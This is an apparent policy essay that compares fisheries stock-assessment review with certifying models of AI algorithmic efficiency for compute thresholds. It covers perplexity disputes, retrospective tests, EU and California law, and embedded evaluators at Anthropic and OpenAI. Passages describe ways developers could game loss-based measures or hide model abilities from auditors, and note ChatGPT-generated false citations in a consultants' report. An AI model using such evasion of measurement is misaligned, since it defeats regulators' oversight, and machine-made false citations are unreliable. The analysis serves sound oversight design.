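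The stock's official status did not change, because the reference points fell too. In 2023 the stock could produce an estimated 1.24 quadrillion eggs, 5% above the new threshold of 1.18 quadrillion but 17% below the old one of 1.49 quadrillion. Comparing a new estimate with an old threshold would be a mistake, as it was for mackerel. But when one correction moves both numbers, the status can stay the same even if the error was large, and a manager who looks only at the status will not notice the error.

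The Maine Department of Marine Resources' *Message from DMR Commissioner* reports that managers cut the menhaden catch limit by 20% for 2026, from 233,550 to 186,840 tonnes, after considering cuts of up to 54%. According to The Fisherman's *ASMFC Cuts Allowable Bunker Catch 20%*, the interstate commission that manages the fishery acknowledged that fishing mortality was certain to exceed its target under the new limit. Making that less than certain would have taken a cut of at least 50%. Managers had to consider more than the biomass estimate, and the target is stricter than the threshold that defines overfishing.

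Critics say the correction did not go far enough. Two lawyers argued for Ault and Luo's figure of 0.52 in a July 2025 letter, which SEDAR (2025) included in its review papers. They warned that the stock might be as low as a quarter of its unfished biomass. They also objected that some of the 2019 article's authors had taken part in the discussions about correcting it, and asked that they be kept out of the peer review. Schueller, a co-author of that article, chaired the subcommittee that chose the new value.

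An independent panel examined the choice and agreed that 0.92 was the best available estimate, according to the interstate commission (ASMFC, 2025). The review is a useful safeguard, though the people whose work was in question had a large part in preparing the case the panel heard.

The usual diagnostics could not show which values were right. When analysts ran the assessment with the challengers' lower values, it fitted all the abundance indices about as well as before. The main differences were in recruitment and fishing mortality, which nobody can observe directly. Finding the error therefore required re-examining the tagging data.

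The reported uncertainty doesn't cover the dispute over M either. Schueller and colleagues ran the model thousands of times with different values of M, and egg production was above the threshold in 77% of the runs. But for fish aged 18 months they drew M only from the range 0.83 to 0.97. That range excludes both the old value and the challengers' value, so the 77% doesn't show how likely egg production is to be above the threshold if the challengers are right.

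The challengers also had trouble getting data. According to the lawyers, the fishing industry refused to let the government release fishing effort records that were more than 55 years old. Ault and Luo had to reconstruct them, and the working group found the reconstruction 99% accurate. AI developers might similarly refuse to give data to outsiders who wanted to check an estimate of algorithmic efficiency, and those records could be much harder to reconstruct.

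In the mackerel case, the scientists who ran the assessment noticed the fault in the tagging data within a year and asked for a review themselves. The menhaden error lasted about five years, although Ault had written to the managers in January 2020. In both cases, people who knew the data well and had a reason to look again found the problem. The formal reviews were still useful because they gave critics somewhere to bring their evidence and gave managers a way to adopt a correction.

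### Whether unwelcome results face harder questions

Reviews can bias the science even if every reviewer is honest and competent. Suppose ten models overestimate their fish stocks by 20% and ten underestimate theirs by 20%. Fishing companies complain about the low estimates, so managers send those ten models for review, and the reviewers fix them all. The average error across the 20 stocks goes from zero to an overestimate of 10%.

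The same thing can happen within a review. Suppose a panel accepts any estimate higher than it expected, but asks for a new model if the first estimate is lower, and then accepts the second estimate regardless. With unbiased models, correct expectations and independent errors of 0.36, the approved estimates would be about 15% too high. The real effect would probably be smaller, because two models of one stock share most of their data. Campaigners who forced a second look only at high estimates would create the opposite bias.

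The evaluation of the Pacific Fishery Management Council's review process lists Satterthwaite (2023) as reading on bias in how scientists prioritise and review assessments. Its interviews found that members of the public did not know how the council chose which stocks to assess, which could allow such bias. The evaluation recommends publishing the priorities each year, with reasons. The choice of stocks matters a great deal on the west coast, where Ralston and colleagues reported in 2011 that fewer than 30% of the stocks in the groundfish plan had ever been assessed.

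A direct test for pressure towards higher catches would count the extra model runs that panels request and check whether the number rises when a model implies a lower catch. The average overestimate of about 10% that Edgar and colleagues measured is weaker evidence. Such pressure might produce that bias, but so could warming seas or poor data. Assessments were more biased in rapidly warming waters and less biased when they had longer data series. Edgar and colleagues suggest that managers may face pressure to choose the most optimistic scenario, and that modellers may adjust a model until it matches their expectations, but they did not test either explanation.

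The menhaden dispute shows how easily each side can suspect the other of this. The lawyers were suspicious because estimated recruitment had changed so much along with M, and they called the change "results-driven". But if natural mortality is lower, fewer young fish are needed to account for the same catches, so estimated recruitment would fall regardless of what result anyone wanted. Their complaint about the 2019 authors was stronger, because it concerned who judged the evidence.

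Edgar and colleagues recommend a "red team", an independent group that managers would encourage to explore pessimistic scenarios. This could offset pressure for higher catches, but it would add bias if the pressure were for lower catches or if there were none. A panel could instead choose its extra model runs in advance, along with its diagnostics, and request them whether the estimate rises or falls.

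### Fatigue, long gaps and missing staff

The consultants' evaluation of the Pacific council's STAR process mainly reflects the opinions of insiders. The consultants read the process's rules and other documents, attended meetings, held ten focus groups in 2025 and interviewed three more people. Of the 36 people in the focus groups, 17 were council members, staff or advisers, and 11 worked for NOAA Fisheries. Three represented the industry, and the focus group for non-governmental organisations had one member.

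Participants generally thought the science was rigorous. They complained about workload and timing, such as long meetings, overlapping deadlines and the reopening of settled questions. Some council members felt they had to revisit scientific issues, while the scientific committee felt pressure to weigh the effects on management. Each body was doing some of the other's job, which made more work for both.

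Like ICES's observers, participants complained of large, unexpected changes in advice after long gaps between benchmarks. But once a benchmark began, the schedule was too tight for some of the science and for proper discussion with stakeholders. New England's fishery managers have a similar complaint. Their council wrote to the region's federal science center about "massive upswings and downswings" in catch advice, according to National Fisherman's *NEFMC warns of breakdown in fisheries science support*. The council blamed changes in methods and in how data sources were used, not changes in the data themselves.

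Shortening the gaps would require more reviews from people who are already tired. The consultants suggest removing redundant steps, spreading the work over three stages, scheduling rest periods and rotating reviewers. Removing steps would free some time, but rotation may need more reviewers than the field has.

The five false citations in the evaluation's first version came from a reference list that the consultants compiled with ChatGPT. Four did not appear in the text, and the fifth supported no important claim. But they made it harder for the council and its scientific committee to discuss the report in March and April 2026, and the consultants withdrew the citations that May.

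The consultants had also used ChatGPT for a first summary of the interview transcripts, and they acknowledge that such tools can turn varied opinions into an overly general consensus. They say they checked the themes themselves and rejected several. They have since linked each recommendation to the comments and documents behind it, which lets readers check the reasoning. The findings on fatigue and long gaps are also plausible because similar complaints have come from other regions.

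Staff cuts since 2025 have made the shortage worse. *Personnel Cuts Threaten Science-Based Fisheries Management* (Marine Fish Conservation Network, 2025) quotes Jon Hare, director of the federal science center in the Northeast, as saying that staff reductions would keep the center from completing its 2025 assignments on schedule. The Southeast center was also far short of its planned staff, and the budget cut proposed for 2027 would leave fewer people to build models and answer reviewers' questions.

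Money also limits the data reviewers have. For years, scientists have wanted a survey of menhaden along the whole coast. Pilot studies have succeeded, but nobody has funded a permanent survey. The states are preparing to take over reading the ages of menhaden caught for bait. In a trial in 2023 and 2024, staff from 12 states and a federal laboratory read the same samples. In the preliminary results, their readings often disagreed and bias was common, probably because many of them do not regularly read menhaden ages. The commission plans further work on precision before the states take over fully. It has scheduled the next menhaden benchmark for 2031.

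## Testing the models that would recalibrate compute thresholds

Reviewers would certify a statistical model that estimates how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing. Officials would use it to calculate how far a compute threshold must fall to keep covering AI systems of the same capability. Most of the tests that fisheries scientists use have a counterpart for this model, and researchers have already published a few of these counterparts, mostly for other purposes.

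### The threshold formula

If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every d months, a threshold meant to hold capability constant has to halve at the same pace. After t months,

threshold = starting threshold × 2^(−t/d)

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate d at 8 months, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14. At 8 months, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would halve three times in 24 months, to 1.25 × 10²⁴. At the ends of the interval, it would fall to 3.6 × 10²³ or 3.0 × 10²⁴. If the regulator left the threshold unchanged for those two years, a developer using just under 10²⁵ FLOP at the end would have the same effective compute as one using just under 8 × 10²⁵ at the start.

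An error in d compounds over time, so the two ends of the interval give thresholds that differ by a factor of 2.9 after one year, 8.5 after two and more than 200 after five. If d is too short, the threshold covers weaker systems than intended, and if d is too long, it misses systems it was meant to cover. The conference version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives a wider interval, about 2 to 22 months. The threshold after two years could then be anywhere from 2.4 × 10²¹ to 4.7 × 10²⁴, a factor of nearly 2,000, whereas the two fish models in the first section differed by a factor of two.

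### Why one halving time may not be enough

The data behind that estimate end in 2023, so it is best treated as historical. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used a different method to study the same period. They trained small language models with and without particular improvements and measured how much compute each one saved. One improvement was the move from the LSTM, an older neural network design, to the Transformer, which current language models use. Together the improvements cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have predicted a factor of 21.7, so an efficiency estimate that combines published improvements this way can be much too high.

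The saving from the Transformer grew with the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the large runs of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and estimated a total gain since 2012 of 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year. Ho and colleagues had found a gain of 22,000 times, or 2.83 times a year. At the slower rate, the compute needed halves about every 11 months, and the threshold after two years would be 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is a long extrapolation from models of at most 29 million parameters, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that the exact figures could be sensitive to the slope they fitted for LSTMs.

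The lower average matters less to a regulator than the dependence on scale, because the formula applies the same d to a threshold of any size. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design that runs only part of the network for each piece of text, might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. It would lower a threshold of 10²⁵ to 2.5 × 10²⁴, but a threshold of 10²⁰ only to about 9 × 10¹⁹. Reviewers would therefore have to certify a curve that gives the saving at each scale.

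They would also have to specify the baseline for measuring savings. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts models trained with ever more compute. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it doesn't grow relative to ordinary Transformers, because the models are always twice as efficient as those. The sensible baseline for a threshold is probably the best method in use when the threshold was set, run at the scale of the threshold, rather than an older method like the LSTM. Davidson thinks the choice of baseline causes little distortion inside AI companies, because he guesses that they measure progress every few months against recent methods. He wants them to publish the data.

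### The dispute over perplexity

Ho and colleagues measured capability by how well a model predicts text. In late 2026, the leading developers argued publicly about whether that is the right measure. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. If it gives the correct token a probability of 0.4, its loss on that token is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. The average loss over a text is the log-perplexity, and lower values mean better predictions. Developers usually measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text.

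In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a measure that developers could share, and published the company's own figures. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each limit only after their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specified milestone.

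A limit on loss would partly remove the need for an efficiency model, since a better pretraining algorithm lowers the loss directly. But before a training run, a developer can plan the compute exactly and can only forecast the loss, so a regulator might keep the compute threshold and use loss to recalibrate it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises them. Loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. Developers can shift the number by changing how they train or how they format the evaluation. And a cap would push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Kaplan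 supports the first point with scores on AECI, a capability index that Anthropic uses:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also reads OpenAI's figures as showing that pretraining hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the progress came from later stages of training.

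One can estimate how much a perplexity limit would miss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. He fitted the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, as a linear function of log-perplexity and release date. At fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models. The ratio is 52%, with an interval of 35% to 75%. A cap on perplexity might therefore at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading companies' closed models, especially if a cap left other kinds of training as the only way to improve.

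Kaplan's objection is convincing against using perplexity as the only measure, but weaker against using it as one of several, which is closer to what Pachocki proposed. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, also think a limit would be better than none, though they prefer other ways of slowing development. The objection is a bigger problem for an efficiency model, which could miss something like half of the progress if it measures capability by loss alone. The threshold would then fall too slowly.

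### Removing recent years

In a retrospective test, analysts would remove recent AI models one year at a time and check whether the efficiency estimates stayed consistent. In fisheries, a positive Mohn's rho is the dangerous result because it means that managers overestimated the stock. For compute thresholds, the danger would be a negative value, since earlier runs would have underestimated efficiency and left the threshold too high.

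This test is only a proposal for compute thresholds, but there is reason to expect that a model with one constant rate would fail it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. As an illustration, if the whole acceleration came from better algorithms, d would have fallen from 8 months to 4.2. After two years, the old rate would put the threshold at 1.25 × 10²⁴, about 6.5 times the correct value of 1.9 × 10²³.

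OpenAI's loss figures have a sharper break. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluator METR, fitted two straight lines to the company's data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Over nine months, the first line predicts a fall of 0.017 and the second a fall of 0.117.

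As with hake and mackerel, reviewers could not tell the cause of a bad retrospective pattern from the pattern alone. Progress may have sped up, or the measurement may have changed. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact in OpenAI's curve, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the curve's shape.

### Forecasting models held back

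Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* is the nearest published counterpart to a fisheries hindcast. It fits several curves to four measures of capability and compares how well each predicts data left out of the fit. On three of the measures, a single straight line from 2023 onwards did worse than two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep.

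That is good evidence of what happened, but weaker evidence of whether anyone could have forecast it. An analyst in early 2024 could not have drawn a line for reasoning models, which developers introduced later that year. A review panel should therefore ask for forecasts that use only the information and categories available at the time.

Epoch AI's test also concerns capability over time, while a threshold depends on capability for a given amount of compute. The test a regulator needs is still a proposal. Analysts would set aside the newest models, predict their scores from their training compute and release dates, and compare the errors with those of a naive forecast, as MASE does for fish. They would treat training compute as known, just as fisheries scientists treat the catch in a hindcast.

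### Conflict between data sources

Another proposed test is a likelihood profile, in which analysts would fix the halving time at 4 months, then 6, 8 and so on, and see which value best fit each source of data. The profile might well be flat, because the leading developers have increased their compute and improved their algorithms at the same time.

Epoch AI estimates software efficiency by combining its index with data on training compute and asking how much of the improvement came from each. Suppose the best score rises by 7 points a year while developers double their compute twice a year, which is close to the 4.1-fold annual growth that Gundlach and colleagues cite. The answer then depends on what a doubling of compute is worth:

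| Points per doubling of compute | Points a year from compute | Points a year from algorithms | Halving time | 10²⁵ FLOP threshold after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 2.4 months | 9.8 × 10²¹ |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 8 months | 1.25 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 36 months | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |

All three rows fit the frontier equally well. The first section described the same problem in fisheries, where one fall in a survey index was consistent with two stock sizes. Gundlach and colleagues cite Whitfill's argument that this correlation between compute and measured efficiency inflated the figure of 22,000, perhaps by a factor of ten. Training small models with new methods, or large ones with old methods, would help separate the two effects, just as a stock is easier to assess when catches have varied.

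Sources can also differ on when the pace changed. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, a pseudonymous writer breaks the ECI down by company. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, but Anthropic's did not do so until late 2025. The writer suspects that the same advance, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, caused both accelerations. If so, a model fitted to the industry's best scores would show a change in the general rate when only the leading company had changed.

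The result also depends on which of a company's models are included. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's scores with public models only, with the Opus family only, and without trend lines. A jump at Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fitted the data quite well. This is compatible with METR's assessment, which rejects a jump only as the sole explanation. A panel reviewing an efficiency model should ask for the same check, using subsets of models chosen beforehand.

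### Changing the measure of capability

Researchers have done the most work on this test. Ivanov measured perplexity on web text, code and miscellaneous writing, and the headline ratio hardly changed. This partly answers the complaint that OpenAI had used only its own code, which newer models are trained on more heavily. Restricting the sample to one company's models could change the ratio more, though 52% stayed within the margin of error.

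Comparing different kinds of measure is less reassuring. Three of Epoch AI's four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, but the fourth did not. The ECI and METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, both show a speed-up in 2024, but it is 90% on the ECI and 40% on the time horizon. The direction of the change is fairly robust, but its size, which determines the threshold, is not.

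The level of capability a regulator wants to hold constant also affects the answer. Gundlach and colleagues found that Transformers needed 7.9 times less compute than LSTMs to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Terms of reference would therefore have to specify the level of capability, because "hold capability constant" is too vague.

### A known trend and an unknown level

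Pretraining loss, like a survey index, shows a trend but not an absolute level. Citing Kaplan's reply, Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

Part of the difference comes from how companies divide text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one splits the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 150, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion, and Ivanov made a correction of this kind.

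A regulator would have trouble if a panel accepted only a model's trend and rejected its level. The threshold formula only multiplies an existing number by a ratio, whereas a catch limit has to be in tonnes. But a fall in loss has to be converted into compute, and the conversion depends on the lowest loss any model could reach. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki's own post lists this unknown floor among its difficulties.

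Suppose loss falls from 0.9 to 0.8 while the developer quadruples its compute. Assume also that the distance between the loss and its floor shrinks in proportion to compute to the power −0.1, which is close to the −0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured on their own data. The equivalent growth in compute is then the earlier distance divided by the later one, raised to the power 10.

| Assumed floor | Distance to the floor | Equivalent growth in compute | Growth in efficiency |
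|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.3 | 17.8 times | 4.4 times |
| 0.3 | 0.6 to 0.5 | 6.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 0 | 0.9 to 0.8 | 3.2 times | 0.8 times |

Depending on the assumed floor, the same fall in loss can mean that algorithms improved more than fourfold or that they got slightly worse. Under this proposal, analysts could easily test for this by varying the floor over a defensible range and reporting how the threshold changes. A panel could reasonably refuse to certify a loss-based model that has not been tested this way.

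### Where the comparison with fisheries fails

Fisheries scientists are used to people responding to a measure, since skippers may misreport catches or buy better sonar. But the fish themselves don't try to hide their numbers, whereas an AI developer both produces the thing being measured and decides how to measure it. Larsen and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of a model trained never to output the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity however capable it was. Subtler changes, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once, could be hard to tell from ordinary research. They suggest that auditors read the training code and data and try to draw out abilities a company has hidden.

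A compute limit may also change the rate of algorithmic progress on which it is based. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, relays the worry that companies would use a pause in pretraining to find better ways to train. Larsen and colleagues add that unused improvements could pile up, then leak or come into use all at once if someone broke the agreement. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest the opposite effect, since limiting compute would slow algorithmic progress if the largest gains appear only at large scale. A formula that contains only elapsed time can't predict either effect, whereas a stock assessment includes a term for fishing mortality and so can predict how a different catch limit would affect the stock.

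Secrecy also limits every test above. Reviewers at ICES can rerun an assessment from archived files, but OpenAI's published losses for 13 models come from a private test set, and METR could share almost none of the data behind its graph of Anthropic's models. Even with full access, the samples would be small. In simulations by Kapur and colleagues, models of a fish stock had 100 years of unbiased data, and more than half of the badly wrong ones still passed the forecast test. With data from only 13 or 19 AI models, passing would be even weaker evidence. Before relying on these tests, a regulator could simulate histories of AI progress with a known halving time and count how often the tests detect a wrong estimate.

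Efficiency can also jump suddenly, which fish stocks seldom do. Even a very large year class of fish takes years to grow, and the survey usually detects it before then. Gundlach and colleagues describe algorithmic progress as long stretches of small refinements with rare, large transitions that may look unimpressive in small experiments. They cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. At a halving time of 8 months, that is about 27 months of progress.

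After a jump, someone has to decide whether it was a single step or the start of a faster trend. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the break in OpenAI's losses in 2026 may be a step. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. Others attribute the recent acceleration at the leading companies to AI systems helping with research, in which case it could continue.

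Suppose a threshold stands at 10²⁴ after a year in which efficiency rose by the usual factor of 2.8 and by a further factor of 10. If the tenfold gain was a single step, the threshold should be 3.5 × 10²³ a year later. If it recurs every year, the threshold should be 3.5 × 10²². The delegations in Lima also had to choose between a single correction and a steady yearly one for jack mackerel. For the compute threshold, the two options differ by a factor of ten within a year, before another year of data could show which is right.

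## Who could certify such a model, and how often

The EU and California both regulate AI models above a compute threshold. Their laws say who may change the threshold and who gives advice, but neither requires experts to certify a model of algorithmic efficiency first. The EU has a panel of 60 experts that could review such a model.

### Who may change a threshold now

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then has extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. Under Article 51, the European Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of algorithmic improvements.

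Under Article 97, the Commission consults experts designated by the member states, adopts the change, and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Either body has three months to block the change and can extend that period by another three.

Article 68 of the Act also provides for a scientific panel, which can advise on which models pose a systemic risk and help develop methods for evaluating capabilities, but the Commission does not need the panel's approval to change the threshold. On 27 July 2026 the threshold was still 10²⁵, nearly two years after the Commission gained the power to amend it.

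California's SB 53 sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Section 22757.14 of the state's Business and Professions Code requires the Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definition of a "frontier model", with the first report due by 1 January 2027. Only the Legislature can change the definition, although earlier drafts of the bill would have given the Attorney General that power, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains.

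An efficiency model may be less useful to California than it seems, because the state wants its definition to cover models "at the frontier", where training compute keeps growing. At the 4.1-fold annual growth mentioned in the last section, a threshold that followed the frontier would rise from 10²⁶ to 4.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. A threshold that held capability constant would fall to 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the compute needed for a given capability halves every 8 months. The first threshold would then be almost 12 times the second, and the EU's phrase about the state of the art could support either. Legislators would have to decide what the threshold is for before reviewers could judge a model.

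*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². A technical body would propose changes to these limits, and each member of an Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, could veto them. The head of the technical body could change a limit immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the old limit would return after 30 days unless the Council approved the change. The articles on thresholds do not provide for outside reviewers.

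Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) also proposes an international agency, which could lower its computation limit to compensate for better algorithms.

### Calling the review and choosing the reviewers

ICES decides which assessment methods to review, and governments cannot order a benchmark. An AI regulator should probably not have sole control over reviews of its own threshold, because it could avoid any that might embarrass it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) partly solves this by letting members of the scientific panel start work on their own initiative. But they receive a fee only for tasks requested by the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, so they would have to volunteer for a review that the office did not want.

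The Commission also has more say over its reviewers than NOAA Fisheries has over CIE reviewers, whom a contractor picks. The Commission selects the panel, appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation, and can appoint a rapporteur and two contributors for each task. Those three would do most of the work of reviewing an efficiency model, so letting the panel choose them would be a simple improvement.

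Panel members serve renewable two-year terms, during which they may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The rule excludes many of the people who know most about training large models. It might also exclude outside evaluators, because companies usually give them access under a contract. METR, for example, has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Company researchers and evaluators could still explain the data to the panel without taking part in its verdict.

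### How reviewers would see the training data

To test an efficiency model, reviewers would need each AI model's training compute, date and scores, and experiments comparing old and new training methods. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of information the company may be unable to publish because it is commercially sensitive.

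In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The company can require them to redact some sensitive findings but cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially.

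The arrangement soon produced a review much like the one a regulator would need. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. METR could disclose that the redactions mattered, and it reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement where they would most want to check it.

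An earlier review had fewer redactions, even though the reviewers had weaker formal rights. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto publication or remove anything it liked, but Anthropic removed nothing. The reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, whereas the later team had extensive non-public data. Evaluators with better access have more secrets to protect, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of a company's openness.

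In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays to publication. A few months' delay might not matter much for a general safety report, but an estimate of efficiency could be out of date by the time it appeared.

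One team can apparently work with several competing companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the team access to their most capable internal models. But that report was about misalignment, and companies may guard their training methods more closely than access to their models.

Public law could make access depend less on goodwill. Under the EU rules, the panel's rapporteur can ask for company data if a third of the members (20 of the current 60) agree. The AI Office must decide within two weeks and can refuse. Only the rapporteur and contributors may see the data, and only for a limited time, so the other 57 members would have to rely on them.

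The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues goes much further, requiring developers to show the technical body all their code and data before any training run above 10²² FLOP, with supervised access, logs and a ban on removing storage devices. If a developer refused, the body could forbid the run. The body would also keep a list of permitted training techniques, so it would know when a more efficient one came into use.

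A workable compromise would be to publish the analysts' code and run it inside each company. Reviewers would leave with only the estimated halving time, its margin of error and the diagnostic results, none of which the company could redact. A second team should repeat the calculation. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has argued that repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. But repeating the calculation would not reveal that a company had left its best models out of the data, so reviewers would also need records of which large training runs had taken place.

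### What the panel would approve

An approval could work like an ICES stock annex. It would specify the data, the capability to hold constant, the baseline, the compute saving at each scale of training, and the changes analysts may make without another review. It should also have an expiry date, which the models approved through SEDAR's research track lacked.

The word "certified" could easily mislead people into thinking that an AI system has been shown to be safe. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, cite a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that evaluations cannot yet provide confident assurance of safety. Certifying an efficiency model would mean only that the method is good enough to adjust a number. But the method would rely on scores from similar evaluations, and those scores can change considerably with the wording of a prompt.

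Someone other than the reviewers should turn the approved estimate into a threshold. An AI law modelled on the rule for US fishery councils would let officials set a stricter threshold than the formula gives, but not a looser one.

Politicians may resist letting a panel certify the model because the threshold determines which companies have legal duties. They could keep control of the important choices by writing the formula and the capability level into law, leaving the panel to approve only the method for estimating the halving time.

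### The fallback if the panel rejects the model

The EU Act and the draft treaty both keep the old threshold if nobody agrees on a change. The alternative is to lower it automatically, for example by a factor of three a year, the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite.

Suppose the threshold is 10²⁴ FLOP, the panel rejects the model, and a replacement takes a year. The last two columns show how much compute the largest run permitted at the end of that year would have needed at the start.

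| Fallback | Threshold after a year | If efficiency triples | If efficiency does not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old threshold | 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| Lower it threefold | 3.3 × 10²³ | 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ |

Keeping the old threshold lets more capable systems through if progress continues. Lowering it bans harmless runs if progress stops, as it could under a treaty that also restricts algorithm research. The better choice depends partly on what the threshold is for. A reporting threshold set too low gives some smaller developers unnecessary paperwork. A ban set too low could stop useful work, but one set too high could allow the systems the treaty is meant to prevent.

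If the old threshold stays in force when the panel rejects a model, a company that benefits from that threshold could withhold data until the panel had to reject the model. Automatic tightening would remove this incentive, although it would give campaigners who want a lower threshold a reason to attack the model. The developers' incentive is probably more dangerous because they control the data, so automatic tightening seems the better fallback, at least for a ban.

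Automatic tightening could not continue for long, however. If the threshold fell threefold each year, a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would reach the treaty's monitoring level of 10²² FLOP after 4.2 years. The treaty also exempts clusters equivalent to no more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If that allowance shrank at the same rate, it would fall to a single chip after two and a half years, and inspectors would have to search for individual chips. Legislators could limit automatic tightening to a year or two, after which they would have to choose a threshold themselves. As with a fishery's "plan B", they should agree on all this before the review starts.

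### How often to review the model

A three-year cycle is reasonable for fish, but AI changes much faster. METR reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that the length of tasks AI models can complete, called their time horizon, doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons would double ten times in three years, growing from one hour of a skilled person's work to 1,024 hours, or about half a working year. Horizons also grow when developers use more compute, so this is not a measure of algorithmic efficiency. But a method approved at the start of a three-year cycle would have to work for very different AI systems by the end.

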